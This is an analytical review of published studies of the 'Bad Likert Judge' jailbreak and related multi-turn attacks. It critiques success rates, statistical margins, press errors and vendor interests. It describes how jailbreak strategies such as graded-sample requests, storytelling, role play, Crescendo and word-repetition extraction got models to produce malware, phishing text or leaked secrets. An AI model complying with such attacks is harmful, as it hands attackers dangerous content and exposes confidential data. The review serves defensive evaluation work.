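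The team tried each strategy on eight goals. Five were kinds of harmful content (self-harm, malware, hate, indiscriminate weapons and criminal activity), and three were leaks of the system prompt, training data or personal information. For each pairing of strategy and goal, the team wrote five prompts and sent each one five times to every product, making 425 attempts per pairing. The team ran the tests and judged the responses by hand because web interfaces are hard to test automatically. The design implies 27,200 attempts in all, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many people judged the responses or how often the judges agreed.

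On the harmful-content goals, Bad Likert Judge succeeded in 45.9% of attempts and Crescendo in 43.2%. The gap was widest for malware, where the success rates were 56.7% and 52.5%.

Two simpler methods did better, with even their lowest success rates above Bad Likert Judge's average. Storytelling, which places the harmful request inside a piece of fiction, needs only one message and succeeded 52.1% to 73.9% of the time, depending on the goal. Role play, which gives the model a character to act out, succeeded 48.5% to 69.9% of the time.

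Unit 42 still concludes that multi-turn strategies are generally better at producing harmful content. Depending on the goal, the two multi-turn strategies averaged 39.5% to 54.6%, while the six single-turn ones averaged 20.7% to 28.3%. But weak strategies pulled the single-turn average down. For malware, storytelling reached 73.9% and role play at least 48.5%, so the other four averaged at most about 12%. Unit 42 acknowledges that its choice of strategies may have biased the comparison, because it picked the two multi-turn strategies it had found most effective but a wide range of single-turn ones.

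Bad Likert Judge revealed a system prompt in only 0.5% of 425 attempts, which corresponds to two successes. Both could have come from the same prompt working twice on one product. This low rate makes the 100% rate for Model 1 in the earlier experiment look even more unusual.

### Why the lead over Crescendo is weak evidence

The 2.7-point lead amounts to about 57 extra successes in 2,125 attempts. Even if all the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3 points either way, so the lead could be due to chance.

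The attempts were not independent, because the team sent each prompt to each product five times. A prompt that fails once will probably fail again on the same product, so the repeats measure the product's consistency but give little evidence of how the technique would do with other prompts. If all five repeats always gave the same result, each technique would have only 425 separate results, and the margin would grow to about 7 points. The same 25 prompts also went to all 17 products. If a prompt's wording alone decided the outcome, each technique would have only 25 separate results and a margin of nearly 28 points. The real margin is probably between these extremes.

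The study also tested a single-turn method that asks a model to repeat a word or letter thousands of times, which can make it output text from its training data. The method succeeded in 2.4% of 425 attempts, or about ten, all on one product.

Changes in test design can also reverse much larger gaps. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight jailbreaks, not including Bad Likert Judge, on three open models. On one model, a method that repeatedly rewords the request beat a method based on nested fiction by 32 points. When the team limited both methods to five responses per request, which also cut the rewording method from five separate searches to one, the rewording method trailed by 50 points.

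Unit 42 avoided one common source of inflated success rates by counting every repeat as a separate attempt, rather than counting a prompt as successful if any of its five tries worked.

### Why 45.9% and 75% are not comparable

Bad Likert Judge averaged about 75% in the six-model test, excluding system prompt leakage. Too much else differed between the tests to attribute the products' lower rate of 45.9% to their own safeguards. Unit 42 ran the main six-model test without content filters, and it could not control what filters or hidden instructions the products used. People judged the products' responses, while a language model judged the earlier ones. The product study left out harassment and sexual content, the categories with Model 4's highest rates. It also reports no baseline, so readers cannot calculate how much Bad Likert Judge raised the rate over direct requests.

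Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many claims about which systems are safer or which attacks are stronger rest on "apples-to-oranges" comparisons of this kind. The product study does support the more modest conclusion that most of the products probably lacked filters as effective as the strictest settings in Unit 42's own filter test, where only about 8% of attempts succeeded. Unit 42 had expected the products to add robust protection to their underlying models, but it jailbroke all 17 in some way.

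### The DeepSeek demonstration

Unit 42's *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* (January 2025) reports tests on a distilled model from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. The team used Bad Likert Judge for three kinds of request related to cybercrime, and Crescendo and Deceptive Delight for others.

The model refused a direct request for a phishing email but wrote one when the team used Bad Likert Judge. When the team asked about malware, the model's first answer was too general to be useful, and it gave specifics only after further messages. This adds to the doubt about the six-model experiment, where the direct requests had no such follow-ups.

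Unit 42 describes "high bypass/jailbreak rates" but doesn't publish the rates or the number of attempts or failures. The selected examples show that the technique can work on this model, but not how often. Readers can't use them to rank the three techniques either, because the team tried each one on different requests. Unit 42 says it has no reason to believe DeepSeek's web-hosted versions would respond differently, but it doesn't report testing them. This is a substantial assumption, because a hosted service may use a larger model and add filters.

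### The Strands Agents implementation

Strands Agents is an open-source toolkit for building and testing AI agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks. In June 2026 it added Bad Likert Judge to the attacks that developers can run against their own agents. In *feat(redteam): add Bad Likert Judge multi-turn attack strategy*, yeomjiwonyeom (2026), who wrote the code, reported a 0% success rate on Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Sonnet 4.x models and one success against Nova Micro, a small Amazon model.

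The 0% is hard to interpret because the contributor doesn't say how many attempts it covers or what they asked for. If the technique's true success rate were 13%, ten attempts would all fail about a quarter of the time. Fifty straight failures would be much stronger evidence that the rate is lower.

yeomjiwonyeom says the 0% matches Unit 42's finding that content filters greatly reduce the attack success rate. But the same passage says the Claude models recognize and refuse the attack, which would be the work of safety training, and it mentions no filter. The relevant comparison is therefore Unit 42's test without filters, and refusals by Claude would be a departure from that result.

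Newer models may resist the technique better. By June 2026 it had been public for nearly 18 months, long enough for developers to train against it. In the product study, an older jailbreak called DAN ("do anything now"), which gives the model a persona without rules, succeeded less than 10% of the time. Unit 42 thinks developers had trained their models to resist known attacks like this one. The Strands result is not documented well enough to show that developers have done the same for Bad Likert Judge.

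In the Nova Micro test, the contributor gave the model a made-up secret, which appeared word for word in its top-grade sample. Planting the secret made this leak easier to verify than Model 1's supposed leak of its system prompt. However, the test measures whether a model keeps its setup confidential, not whether it refuses to write harmful material. yeomjiwonyeom points out that "the denominator is 1" and calls the result an existence proof.

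The sample began with a refusal but then gave the secret, which yeomjiwonyeom says is common with this technique. This fits the idea that a model may write the top-grade sample even when it detects that it should refuse. But this is only one reply from a weak model, and a refusal in the text doesn't show what the model represented internally.

### Cisco's multi-turn tests

The networking and security company Cisco has published much larger tests of multi-turn attacks in general. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports on 6,986 such attacks against 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Success rates ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *All Major LLMs Exposed to Multi-Turn Manipulation, Warn Researchers*, is accurate for the models tested but leaves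 out the elevenfold difference between the lowest and highest success rates.

Conley and Chang compare five families of attack, which do not include Bad Likert Judge. The most similar family is probably role play, which had the highest average success rate, at 29.89%. Crescendo had the lowest, at 20.04%.

In these results, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had multi-turn attack success rates of 13.0% to 13.5%, while Nova Micro's was 30.85%. Nova Micro also had the highest single-turn rate of the 15 models, at 64.91%. One success against Nova Micro in the Strands test is therefore little evidence that Bad Likert Judge is a strong technique.

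Whether multi-turn attacks worked better than single-turn ones depended on the model. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from 18.10% with single-turn attacks to 73.35% with multi-turn ones, but all three Amazon models had lower rates under multi-turn attacks. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast reduced its multi-turn rate from 88.30% to 43.47%, but people who use a model through a consumer product may not know which setting it runs on.

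Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product might have, and their prompts favor attacks that are likely to succeed. Their margins of error have a problem similar to the one in Unit 42's product study. They treat each attack as independent, but the 6,986 attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or nearly five per conversation. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the true margins could be up to about twice as wide.

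### Press coverage

Security and technology news sites reported on Bad Likert Judge within days. Most relied on Unit 42's figures, though Techopedia ran a small trial of its own. The Hacker News and SC Media both repeated the increase of "more than 60%" without saying whether it meant percent or percentage points. The Hacker News also repeated the impossible 89.2-point reduction from filters.

Some outlets named the companies behind the tested models, although Unit 42 had withheld the names. The Hacker News listed Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Montalbano's *‘Bad Likert Judge’ Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails of OpenAI, Other Top LLMs*, on the news site Dark Reading, gave the same list with "Azure" in place of Microsoft. Candid.Technology's *New Likert jailbreak technique can bypass LLM safety measures* correctly reported that the models were anonymous.

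Neither outlet explains where the names came from. A likely source is the part of the article that refers readers to "widely used content filtering types". All six companies offer filters or similar safeguards, and "Azure" makes more sense as the name of a service with a filter than as a model developer. If the names came from there, the reporters mistook a list of possible defenses for a list of tested models. The usage policies that Unit 42 used to choose its categories are probably not the source, since they include Anthropic's and the press lists leave Anthropic out. Unit 42 could also have given the names to reporters privately, but neither outlet says it did.

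The mistake matters because readers may assume that each of the six companies made one of the six models. They could then conclude that OpenAI's model failed most of the time, but the published results don't show which model was OpenAI's, or whether the test included one.

Montalbano also attributes jailbreaks mainly to the computational limits of language models, but Unit 42 offers that explanation only for single-turn attacks, not for Bad Likert Judge.

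In *Cybersecurity researchers discover “Bad Likert Judge,” a new AI jailbreaking technique*, a short notice from the law firm Hogan Lovells, Salminen and Swaroop wrote that the technique raised the success rate "by an average of 75%" and that filters reduced it by 89.2%. They gave both figures as percentages, where Unit 42 had used "percentage points". This change probably happens to make the filter figure correct, but the 75% is wrong both in percentage points and as a relative increase. They also wrote that the technique uses the model's guardrails as a judging system, which confuses the model's ability to recognize harm with its training to refuse.

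### Adoption in testing tools

Two testing tools have adopted versions of the technique. Strands Agents lists it in its release notes as a new feature, alongside Crescendo. *Attack strategies*, part of the toolkit's documentation, describes Bad Likert Judge as one of five built-in attacks and credits Unit 42. The attack follows a fixed script, so it needs no second model to write the attacker's messages and is typically among the cheapest to run. The documentation warns that no attack reliably suits a given type of harm and recommends running several. It suggests starting with an adaptive attack such as Crescendo and a scripted one, giving SequentialBreak rather than Bad Likert Judge as the example.

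Promptfoo's *Likert-based Jailbreaks Strategy* describes a looser adaptation for Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications. This version puts everything into a single message, uses a two-point scale, and alternates between framing the task as ethical evaluation and as creative writing. The single message may not matter much, judging by Microsoft's study of Crescendo. The creative framing is a bigger change because it brings the attack closer to storytelling. A success with Promptfoo's version would therefore not confirm Unit 42's results.

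The technique's adoption in testing tools is some evidence that it is useful to defenders. Developers can run it easily and repeat it whenever they change a model or its instructions. Adoption is much weaker evidence that the attack often succeeds, because a variety of attacks makes a testing tool more useful even if some of them rarely work.

### Unit 42's commercial interest

Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells AI security products and services, so it benefits when customers worry about jailbreaks. The original article has little direct advertising beyond links to related products and contact details for Unit 42's incident response team. Its main advice is to turn on content filters, and the filters Unit 42 tested came with the AI services it was already using. Unit 42's follow-up study of web products and its follow-up article on DeepSeek are more promotional. Near the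 beginning, both recommend the company's products and a paid security assessment.

The sales pitch is also only loosely connected to the experiments. It emphasizes monitoring employees' use of AI, especially chatbots their employer hasn't approved. The experiments tested deliberate attempts to obtain harmful content, which an outside attacker can make from a personal account, where an employer's monitoring would have no effect.

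Unit 42 says that research on such methods can help defenders prepare, and the testing tools support that claim. It also published results that make its technique look less impressive, including the low rates for Model 5 and the higher rates for storytelling. But its two most misleading numbers overstate the attack (a gain of "over 75 percentage points") and the recommended defense (an 89.2-point reduction). These look like careless mistakes, but a company with something to sell has less reason to catch errors that exaggerate its results.

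Unit 42 also cautions that the technique "targets edge cases" and does not necessarily reflect typical use. This fairly describes ordinary users, who have no reason to ask a chatbot for graded samples of harmful text, but it is less reassuring about attackers, who can seek out edge cases and need only one successful attempt.

Cisco reported that every model it tested failed some multi-turn attacks. It argues that companies need protection outside the model, and mentions its own product, AI Defense. The argument may well be right, since Unit 42's filter test also supports it, but Cisco and Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, both sell security products, so neither is a neutral source.
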